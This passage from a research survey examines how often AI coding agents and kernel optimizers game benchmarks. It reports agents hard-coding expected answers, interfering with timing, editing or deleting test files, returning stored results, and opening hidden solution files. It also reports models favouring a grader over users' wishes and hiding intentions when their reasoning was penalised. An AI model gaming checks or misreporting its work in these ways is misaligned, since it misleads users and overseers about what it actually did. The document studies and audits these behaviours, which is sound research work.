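- **Known properties.** The rows of a softmax must add up to 1.

A coverage check would not have caught the chunked kernel, although they write that any one of the three checks would have caught both kernels. The chunked kernel's rows add up to 384 only if it filled all 384 chunks. Coverage also misses a kernel that fills its whole output with wrong numbers of about the right size. Relative error and the row totals each catch both kernels, but a relative-error check wouldn't catch the trick in the Sakana case, where the leftover numbers are exactly correct.

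According to Agarwal and colleagues, the two kernels arose "with no optimisation pressure", at a setting that makes a model's answers fairly random. Nobody had trained the models to score well on KernelBench, so ordinary error is a more likely explanation than a learned trick. Chunks of 1,024 are a natural size for a GPU program, and code that works on short rows can fail on very long ones. The kernels' passing shows a flaw in the check, but we would need other evidence to determine whether a model intended to exploit it.

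People still applied some pressure by ranking the results by speed, because even a few kernels that skip work by accident are likely to rank near the top. If developers used the same score as a training reward, which KernelBench's format lends itself to, training would make those errors more common.

Agarwal and colleagues rechecked the claimed speedups. On the 56 tasks where an all-zero output fails the correctness check, they confirmed 22 speedups for GPT-5.6, the strongest model they tested. The median was 1.235× and the largest was 3.057×. The best model with downloadable weights had three confirmed speedups.

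Stricter checks also produced errors. At one point, the researchers gave the reference and the candidate different random weights, which made three correct convolution kernels appear to be wrong by 140%. They found some of their errors by running a known-good kernel through the whole process. They also built their own benchmark for recommendation-system kernels, and its first draft had nearly the same flaw as KernelBench. The largest correct value in one task was 0.0125, barely above the tolerance of 0.01. In the corrected version, the largest value in every task is at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

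## Benchmark audits: how often AI code optimizers game the target

Cases like Wafer's 104× kernel don't show how common gaming is, since people mostly write up the striking ones. Several groups have tried to measure the rate by checking large numbers of programs that AI systems had tried to speed up. Their figures range from under 1% to 74%, largely because each group counted something different.

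### Rejected submissions in SOL-ExecBench

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe a benchmark from the chipmaker Nvidia with 235 GPU programming tasks drawn from 124 AI models. It scores a kernel by how close it comes to the fastest time the hardware allows:

score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L)),

where K is the kernel's time, B is the time of a good existing version and L is the hardware limit. Matching the existing version scores 0.5, and reaching the limit scores 1. If B is 100 microseconds and L is 50, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67. A time below L means that something is wrong with either the limit or the kernel, so the researchers investigate.

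AI agents optimized every task over several rounds to produce good existing versions, building on valid solutions from earlier rounds. Automatic checks and an AI judge that read the code rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, which implies a total of about 4,060.

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
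| Interfered with the measurement of time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Did work where the clock didn't count it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Stored a correct answer and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming each submission belongs to only one type. The counts include only what the checks caught, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower if the judge rejected legitimate kernels.

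### When lower precision is gaming

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, and the usual 16-bit format holds about three. GPUs multiply 16-bit numbers much faster, so a kernel can run faster by converting its 32-bit inputs to 16 bits, multiplying them, and converting the result back. The output then has the right type but fewer correct digits.

Tests often miss the error from rounding numbers to 16-bit floating point. Rounding 0.1 changes it by only about 0.00002, far below a tolerance of 0.001. But 2,049 rounds to 2,048, so a program that subtracts 2,048 from 2,049 gets 0 instead of 1.

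Lin and colleagues don't count such a conversion as gaming if the output type matches the input type and the results meet a tight tolerance, because some tasks don't need all 32 bits. As with `-ffast-math`, the measured time can't show whether the user would accept the looser arithmetic. Someone has to decide that for each task, and a benchmark's designers do so when they set the tolerance.

### KernelBench-Verified: hidden inputs and a faster baseline

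In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Stanford made the opposite choice about precision and let the PyTorch baseline use TF32, a mode that rounds the inputs of 32-bit matrix multiplications to 19 bits. TF32 keeps about as many significant digits as the usual 16-bit format. Users can switch it on with one line of code, and the researchers argue that a fair comparison should include it.

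Zhang and colleagues also changed KernelBench's correctness test, which usually fills its inputs with random numbers between 0 and 1. They tested each kernel on those inputs and on the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and counted it as wrong if it failed on any of the four sets. The models didn't see the extra inputs.

Each of seven models wrote five kernels per task, without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted. Under the original method, kernels from the best model, GPT-5.5, ran 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. With both changes, they ran 0.88 times as fast, and the other models' kernels were also slower than PyTorch on average.

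The largest false speedup came from ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. KernelBench applies it to a matrix of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is identical to the input. If the matrix is the size used in the test, GPT-5.5's program returns the input without processing it, for a reported speedup of 374×. At any other size, it runs a proper ReLU kernel.

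A real ReLU kernel has to read 1.6 billion four-byte numbers and write the same amount. That takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the GPU's peak memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second, and PyTorch's kernel should be fairly close to this limit. Negating the inputs exposed the shortcut, because the output should then have been all zeros. Testing with matrices of other sizes, as Sakana's robust-kbench does, would have missed it.

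### How much of the fall came from gaming

Most of the fall from 1.43× to 0.88× came from the faster baseline, as GPT-5.5's results on two groups of tasks show:

| Tasks | Original speedup | Effect of hidden inputs | Effect of faster baseline | Final speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: single operations | 1.37× | −15% | −23% | 0.90× |
| Level 2: chains of operations | 1.67× | −3% | −47% | 0.85× |

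Because the effects multiply, they are compared on a logarithmic scale, where the hidden inputs account for almost 40% of the fall at Level 1 but only about 5% at Level 2. TF32 speeds up matrix multiplications and convolutions, which dominate Level 2. Level 1 includes many simple operations like ReLU, where a shortcut is easy to find.

Some kernels that failed on the hidden inputs had ordinary bugs. One calculated a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but the two numbers can be nearly equal, and subtracting them then leaves mostly rounding error. The kernel passed on inputs between 0 and 1, but was off by up to 0.236 when they were three times as large and by up to 0.089 when they were a hundredth of the size. Using this formula is a well-known mistake that human programmers also make.

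The models may still be able to write fast kernels, despite their slow average under the new baseline. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in a 16-bit format, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on Level 2, even with the hidden inputs. PyTorch uses the GPU's fast matrix circuits by default in that format, so there is no slow baseline to exploit.

Stricter tests can also raise a model's average speedup. Cutting the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered GPT-5.5's share of correctly solved Level 1 tasks from 99% to 83% but raised its average speedup from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average covers only correct kernels, and the tighter tolerance mostly removed slow ones that accumulate rounding errors by adding up many numbers.

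Testing on hidden inputs does not help when the task itself is flawed. In three Level 2 tasks, the correct answer is always zero. One reduces each row to its largest value, then subtracts the average of that single value, which leaves zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros on all three, for speedups of 71×, 34× and 235×. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks because these kernels are correct on every ordinary input.

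### Six kernels that passed both corrections

After both corrections, 453 kernels still ran faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 read the code of each one and judge whether it was gaming the benchmark. Both models flagged the same six kernels, which the researchers then reviewed by hand:

| Task | Written by | Speedup | Shortcut | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
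| Hinge loss | Kimi K2.6 | 8.3× | applied labels to rows instead of columns | gaming |
| Cumulative product | GPT-5.5 | 4.3× | stopped when the product reached zero | gaming |
| Chain with a convolution | GPT-5.5 | 2.2× | assumed at most 64 channels | legitimate |
| Vision transformer | GPT-5.5 | 1.7× | assumed vectors of at most 128 numbers | legitimate |
| NetVLAD, an image summary | Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1× | used a constant instead of calculating a length | gaming |
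| LSTM, a network for sequences | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.02× | started from zeros instead of random values | gaming |

The researchers accepted the two kernels with fixed sizes because GPU programmers routinely fix sizes to gain speed, and the sizes matched the task.

The hinge-loss kernel averages about a billion products of random predictions and labels. Mixing up rows and columns makes almost every product wrong but hardly changes the average. Zhang and colleagues call this exploiting the inputs, although mixing up two indexes is also a common programming error.

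The researchers' verdict on the cumulative product kernel seems too harsh. The kernel multiplies the numbers in a row and stores each running product. After about 150 numbers between 0 and 1, the product is too small for the format and becomes exactly zero, so the kernel leaves the rest of the row at zero. The researchers write that a long run of values above 1 would break the kernel, but the loop in the published code stops only at an exact zero, and zero times any finite number is still zero. The kernel fails only if infinity or NaN appears later in the row, the same cases that GCC may ignore under `-ffinite-math-only`.

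The LSTM case is ambiguous for another reason. The reference draws its starting values at random, so it has no single correct output, and those values barely affect the result after 512 steps anyway.

The researchers' figure of four gaming kernels (0.9%) also depends on excluding kernels that only one judge flagged. Claude flagged eight more, whose incorrect algebra happened to stay within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 flagged another 34, mostly over NaN and other edge cases. Counting the eight would raise the share of faulty kernels to 2.6%, and counting all 42 would raise it to about 10%.

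For the four tasks with kernels that gamed the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs and exact sizes from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the shortcuts reappeared. This is weak evidence that hiding the inputs works, because they don't report rerunning the original prompt, which might also have produced clean kernels. Hiding the sizes also removes information that models need for legitimate optimizations.

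### Optimizing for 100 steps

The highest rates come from agents that kept revising the same code over many steps. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) found that 73.8% of optimizations on KernelBench raised the visible score without a real gain. The rate was 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems such as scheduling and packing.

An appendix to the group's next paper, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), gives the full design. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the agent saw how fast its kernel ran alone, and the hidden test measured how fast a complete model trained with that kernel. The researchers counted a result as gaming if the kernel alone was faster than the original but training wasn't, or if the hidden test failed. On ten ALE-Bench problems, the agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the hidden score covered the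 full set.

Under this definition, a legitimate optimization can count as gaming. A faster kernel barely speeds up training if it accounts for only a small part of the running time, and measurement noise could hide the gain. So 73.8% is better read as the share of speedups that didn't carry over to a real workload.

The models' ranking also depended on the benchmark. Without any countermeasure, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on KernelBench (84.0%) and the lowest on ALE-Bench (33.3%). GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on KernelBench (70.5%) and the highest on ALE-Bench (55.7%).

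The abstract reports that gaming on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The full paper describes these figures as the share of tasks with a visible success minus the share with a real one. That difference equals the gaming rate if every task with a real success also has a visible one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents make most of their legitimate gains early, after which the search increasingly selects exploits.

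A rise like this doesn't require the agent to change its behavior. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of producing a kernel that is fast, wrong and able to pass the visible test. The chance of at least one such kernel after n steps is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 10% for 10 steps and 63% for 100. Since the agent keeps the best score, a single one may be enough.

The researchers also tried self-critique. At some steps, the agent reviewed its own history for signs of gaming, and any warning went into its later prompts. The table gives the gaming rates for the three models together:

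| When the agent reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped on KernelBench but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain, so some of these differences may be chance. Reviewing each new best score had the largest effect on both benchmarks, but in opposite directions.

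The group later saw less gaming after changing how it selected agents. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent repeatedly rewrite the code that controls another agent's search and memory. They kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better on hidden scores. None of the tasks used for selection involved GPU kernels, yet the gaming rate on kernel tasks fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. Selecting on hidden scores may favor agents that are less prone to gaming, though these figures come from a single eight-day run.

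### Gaming in whole software projects

GSO (Global Software Optimization) tests agents on more than 100 tasks from 10 real codebases. Each task starts from the code before a human developer made it faster. An agent succeeds if its version passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of the developer's speedup. According to Epoch AI's *GSO*, the prompt includes instructions to keep the code functionally equivalent and not to "overoptimize for just the specific inputs" in the example script.

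In November 2025, Shetty and Jain introduced HackDetector to identify when agents game a benchmark. It gives GPT-5 the tests, the developer's change, the agent's change and a list of criteria. GPT-5 judges each case several times, and HackDetector takes the majority verdict. By this measure, agents gamed the benchmark in 30% of attempts on average. The correctness tests caught many of these, but 18% of all attempts gamed it and still passed. For OpenAI's o3, that figure was up to 30%.

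In one task, a library could fetch rows much faster if their positions were consecutive. The developer's version checks every position, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's version checks only the first, middle and last. In the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those three are consistent with a consecutive list, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests were unlikely to catch this error because they used only fully regular or random lists, and random lists almost never pass the three-point check.

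GSO now shows a second score for each model that excludes the gaming HackDetector finds. With this adjustment, o3 fell from second place to sixth. GSO's winter update (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to solve 25% of the tasks. Neither that update nor the project's news list up to February 2026 includes new gaming rates.

### Hidden tests and AI judges

Hidden tests and AI judges catch different problems. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark where agents can easily cheat on programming problems, found that an AI judge was very good at spotting clear cases and that hidden tests added little. Agents there can cheat by writing the expected answers into the program, which is easy to see in the code. A poor variance formula is much harder to notice by reading the code, and running it on larger numbers is a more reliable way to find the error.

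A judge is more useful when the output is correct but the agent hasn't done the job. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, trained GPT-5 with a reward that was 0 for a wrong kernel and otherwise

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(0.8 − s)),

where s is the speedup over a version that PyTorch's compiler had optimized. Calling an existing PyTorch operation is safe, and if it matches the baseline's speed, it earns 0.55. A new kernel that is twice as fast earns 0.77 but could fail and earn nothing. The researchers saw programs that called the existing operation and then ran a kernel that only copied the result, added zeros or did work that nothing used. Others defined a kernel but never called it. An automatic check could reject programs with no reachable kernel, but the rest needed an AI judge. Tehrani and colleagues don't say how often each type occurred.

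Showing agents more tests has had mixed results. *SpecBench* (Zhao and colleagues) gave agents 30 large programming tasks in which the target was passing tests rather than speed. Adding visible tests that combined several features cut the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests from 35 points to 9 for a database, but widened it by 25 points for a C compiler.

Deliberate exploits were rare in that study, but the compiler task produced an extreme one. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compiled the visible test programs with GCC and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

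### Types of gaming and the share from undefined behavior

All four kinds of gain appear in these audits:

| Kind of gain | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | returning zeros when the correct answer is always zero |
| Undetected error | too little precision, stored answers, the ReLU shortcut, the three-point check |
| Unmeasured cost | a faster kernel that needs more memory |
| Tampering with the check | interfering with the clock or the test setup |

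Of the 589 submissions that Lin and colleagues rejected, about 55% were undetected errors, including those that used lower precision or stored answers, and at least 40% were tampering. None were permitted use, partly because the researchers had removed tasks with loopholes in their definitions.

Losses outside the target metric are harder to count because most benchmarks don't measure them. Zhang and colleagues measured memory and found that 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch. Some of those kernels were also slow, so not all of them traded memory for speed. For one network, Gemini 3 Flash stored rearranged copies of the weights to save time, but its version used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at about a quarter of the speed.

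Very little of the recorded gaming seems to involve undefined behavior. The four named types in the SOL-ExecBench table make up 95% of the rejections, and none of them depends on an operation that a language standard leaves undefined. None of the four gaming kernels that Zhang and colleagues confirmed does either. The categories published for the other audits are too broad for an estimate.

These audits would probably miss many gains from undefined behavior, though. Tests on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal missing safety checks, such as the stack canaries that Claude Opus 4 deleted, and an AI judge might regard the deletion as a normal optimization. The low share includes only the gaming that auditors caught, so it is weak evidence of how often AI optimizers remove such protections.

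### Why the rates differ

The rates have different numerators and denominators:

| Audit | What counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOL-ExecBench | caught by automatic checks or an AI judge | submissions | 14.5% |
| KernelBench-Verified | a kernel from at least one of seven models passed the usual inputs but failed hidden ones | tasks | 14.0% |
| KernelBench-Verified | confirmed by two AI judges and the researchers | fast kernels that passed all tests | 0.9% |
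| Self-improving agents, KernelBench | visible gain without a real gain | optimizations | 73.8% |
| Self-improving agents, ALE-Bench | visible gain without a real gain | optimizations | 46.8% |
| GSO | passed the tests but judged to be gaming | attempts | 18% |

The first two rates are almost equal by coincidence. If each of seven models independently gamed 2% of the tasks, about 13% of the tasks would be gamed by at least one model, since 1 − 0.98⁷ is 0.13. A rate of 14.0% per task could therefore occur even if the rate per model were much lower.

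The agents also had different opportunities to game the target. Models in KernelBench-Verified answered without feedback, while the self-improving agents had 100 steps to find a weakness in the visible test. The models changed between November 2025 and July 2026, so a lower rate in a later audit could reflect better models, stricter tests or a narrower definition of gaming.

Even within one audit, the measured rate of gaming depends on how success is defined. In GSO, 18% of attempts involved gaming and passed the correctness tests, but only 1–5% also reached 95% of the human developer's speedup.

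## Behavioral experiments: whether AI agents know they are gaming the target

When GCC deletes an overflow check, it applies a fixed rule and has no information about why the programmer wrote the check. An AI agent can read the task description, the tests and sometimes the code that calculates its score, and it can often describe what the user wants. So it may recognize that a shortcut defeats the purpose of a task and take the shortcut anyway.

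Whether an agent knows it is gaming the target makes no difference to whether a benchmark result is valid, but NIST calls a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions a separate issue that matters for real-world use. The agent's knowledge also affects the remedy, since clearer instructions should help an agent that misunderstood the task but may do little for one that already understood it.

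Researchers can look at what an agent writes while it works, how it answers questions about its work afterwards, and whether it behaves differently under clearer instructions. All of this evidence is indirect. An agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its behavior. An agent that admits afterwards that a shortcut was improper may have realized this only when asked.

### METR's experiments with o3

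In 2025, METR tested OpenAI's o3 on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and found that it gamed 30.4% of its runs. On HCAST, METR's more general set of tasks, the rate was 0.7%, according to figures cited in *EvilGenie*. How often the same model appears to cheat can therefore vary widely with the tasks.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the models knew that users wouldn't want them to cheat, but they did so anyway.

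METR also added various instructions to a task that o3 usually gamed. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs gamed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

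The percentages are all multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 runs per instruction. In that case, the drop from 80% to 70% is only two runs and could easily be chance. But if o3 had misunderstood what the designer wanted, at least one of these instructions should have helped a lot.

A later replication did find something that helped. In a one-week project from December 2025, published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, a participant gave o3 one RE-Bench task ten times. The task was to speed up a program that trains a model while keeping the trained model nearly the same. An AI judge found that o3 gamed all ten runs by avoiding the real work. o3 kept doing this when the participant explained that it had to train its own model, and when they rewrote the whole prompt more clearly.

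The participant then warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, and o3 gamed only three of ten runs. The warning didn't explain what counted as cheating, so in the other seven runs o3 probably already knew roughly which methods the user would reject. The model may have responded to the threat to its score, since METR's plain request not to cheat had no effect.

The experiment used a single task with ten runs per prompt, and the participant had checked the judge on only a few examples. The participant called the warning effective but brittle. The gaming returned when the prompt was written like a casual request from a colleague, without the warning.

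### EvilGenie: coding agents with access to the tests

RE-Bench tasks are long and few, so they show little about how often agents cheat on ordinary programming problems. *EvilGenie* (November 2025) covers 154 hard problems from the LiveCodeBench collection. For each problem, an agent has ten minutes and a folder where it can read and edit every file, including the problem, its solution, some test cases and the program that runs them.

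The benchmark detects gaming in three ways. It withholds up to ten test cases from the agent, checks whether the agent has edited or deleted the test files, and uses AI judges to read the solution. A person then reviews any flagged cases.

On the 145 problems with clear and consistent tests, outright gaming was rare:

| Behavior | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
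|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote expected answers into the program | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files before testing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Wrote a partial solution that suited the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The partial solutions are hard to classify. One of Claude's programs solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all larger ones, with a code comment explaining that most large test cases "likely have answer 0". Claude evidently knew the program wasn't a general solution, but a programmer who runs out of time might also hand in a best guess. The benchmark's designers count such programs as misaligned behavior, though not as reward hacking.

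Hidden tests couldn't reliably separate gaming from ordinary error. Of 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's partial solutions passed every hidden test.

On the nine other problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. The agents wrote expected answers into their programs much more often on these problems. Codex did so on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. One of the problems has a vast number of correct answers for one input, but the test accepts only one arbitrary pair of numbers. An agent that stores this pair violates the problem's purpose but does what the test requires. People can reasonably disagree about whether the agent should follow the purpose or the test, as in the dispute between C programmers and compiler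 writers.

### BaitBench: shortcuts that agents can ignore

An agent facing a faulty test may have no honest way to succeed. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven newer agents prediction tasks with shortcuts they could ignore. In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user or device, and the number to predict is

target = effect of the measured features + entity's own offset + noise.

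The features account for about 40% of the variation, the offset for another 40% and noise for the rest. Each entity has four rows in the training data and one in the public test, so an agent can predict the fifth target well by averaging the other four. This fails on the hidden test, which contains only new entities with unknown offsets.

Across this and two other tasks, AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as gaming. Rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often recorded no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6.

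The overall rate exaggerates how often agents knowingly did something unwanted. Half the runs used a prompt that asked for the best public score and didn't mention new entities. Averaging an entity's past values is a sensible method if the user wants predictions for existing customers, so in those runs it looks more like permitted use. The judges were also instructed to count ordinary optimization as gaming if the result failed on the hidden data.

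In the other half of the runs, the prompt listed entity overlap and duplicated data as invalid ways to improve the score, and instructed agents to discard such solutions and report the problem. Agents still gamed 54.0% of these runs, compared with 60.2% under the ordinary prompt. GPT-5.4 improved most, with its gaming rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, although that increase could be due to chance.

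Another AI model read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges considered gaming. In 43% of them, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. In 17%, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the solution anyway. Another 33% contained only general remarks about overfitting, which is when a model fits its data too closely to work elsewhere. Prasad and colleagues count this last group among the 92.4% of runs that they report showed some awareness, but a general remark about overfitting doesn't show that the agent had noticed the particular shortcut.

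The stricter prompt changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. In the 238 pairs of runs where the agent gamed the task under both prompts, the share that openly questioned the method rose from 9.7% under the ordinary prompt to 26.5% under the stricter one. An agent's silence under an ordinary prompt is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed a problem.

Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't reduce gaming either. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the gaming rate was 55.6% without the labels and 56.3% with them.

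### Whether newer models game less

*EvilGenie* cites an improvement that Anthropic reported in the system card published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a set of coding tasks prone to gaming, Anthropic's classifier flagged 14% of Sonnet 4's runs but only 1% of Sonnet 4.5's. *EvilGenie*'s own tests found no gaming by Sonnet 4.5 on clear problems.

Harder tests bring the rates back up. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for tasks with no legitimate solution:

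| Model | Coding | Coding, told not to game | Using a computer's graphical interface | Graphical interface, told not to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview did better on every measure and responded more to the instruction. Opus 4.6 had a higher rate on the graphical tasks with the same instruction.

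Cheating has not declined steadily across OpenAI's models. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR estimated that the longest tasks the model could complete half the time were about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, but more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure reliable and notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

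Newer models can also avoid one kind of shortcut but still use another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues placed shortcuts in text games such as Wordle and automatically recorded when models used them. The older o3 opened a hidden file containing the solution in 29.1% of its series of games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.8%, and GPT-5.4 in none. But all three exploited a bug in the game's code at similar rates (35% for o3, 28% for GPT-5.4 and 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6).

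*Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports that the newest Claude models had a gaming rate of 0% on a benchmark of tasks that require tools. But Rogero notes that models that behave well on the benchmark's standard tasks may start gaming on harder versions. Gaming rates have fallen on some fixed tests, but the evidence doesn't show that they have fallen in general.

### Error, learned habit or deliberate choice

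An agent may game a target through an ordinary error that raises its score, a habit it learned in training, or a deliberate choice to use a method it recognizes as unwanted.

Ordinary error is enough to explain some cases, such as the softmax kernels that arose without optimization pressure, because a search for speed also keeps mistakes that happen to make code faster. Errors can also make a model look better than it is. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes models that appeared to behave safely in a simple simulated world only because they had misunderstood it.

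A model can't take a long series of steps toward a hidden answer by accident. According to Rogero, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then searched for the encoded answers and tried to decode them. It succeeded in two runs and failed in 16. These steps show that the model was trying to get the answers, but they don't show that it thought anyone would object.

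The best evidence for learned habits comes from comparing versions of a model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports an experiment with two copies of an OpenAI model trained on programming tasks, one with a weak grader and one with a strong grader. Only the copy with the weak grader learned to cheat.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. They used eight settings, five of which involved no coding. Gaming rose by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier version, with much larger increases in the coding settings. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

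A habit should sometimes appear even when it brings no benefit. Gemini deleted EvilGenie's test files after its solution had passed, when doing so couldn't raise the score. In one run, it planned the deletion before writing any code. EvilGenie suggests that Gemini may have learned in training to clean up its own test files.

Deliberate gaming should depend more on what the agent believes about the task and its consequences. The disqualification warning fits this explanation, as do the BaitBench agents that questioned a method and then submitted it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found another example in a task with an empty input file, where many models invented the missing answer. When the researchers told them to skip any task they couldn't solve, the gaming rate fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. The models could evidently tell that the task was impossible, so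 many of the invented answers weren't simple mistakes. But some models may have thought they had to submit something.

Other observations could result from either habit or choice. Roth and colleagues found that a model that had used a shortcut in one game almost always used it again in the next. They call this addictive, but the model still had the earlier games in its context and may have reused a method that worked. Telling models not to cheat reduced gaming but did not end it, which could mean that a habit is hard to suppress or that some models choose to disobey.

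More reasoning should reduce gaming if gaming is a reflex, and increase it if gaming takes planning. In the eight settings, all six models gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models had their highest gaming rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. These results suggest that both reflex and planning may contribute to gaming.

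Training may also teach a model to make such choices. Rogero describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave versions of o3 different beliefs about what users wanted and what the grading program would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 favored the grader, more strongly as training progressed. A fixed habit, such as deleting test files, wouldn't change with the model's beliefs about the grader.

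Written reasoning can reveal such a preference, but it may become less useful as evidence. Rogero cites research in which penalizing models for suspicious reasoning led them to hide their intentions and keep cheating. A more direct test would be to leave a familiar shortcut in place, tell the agent truthfully that it no longer raises the score, and see whether the agent still uses it.
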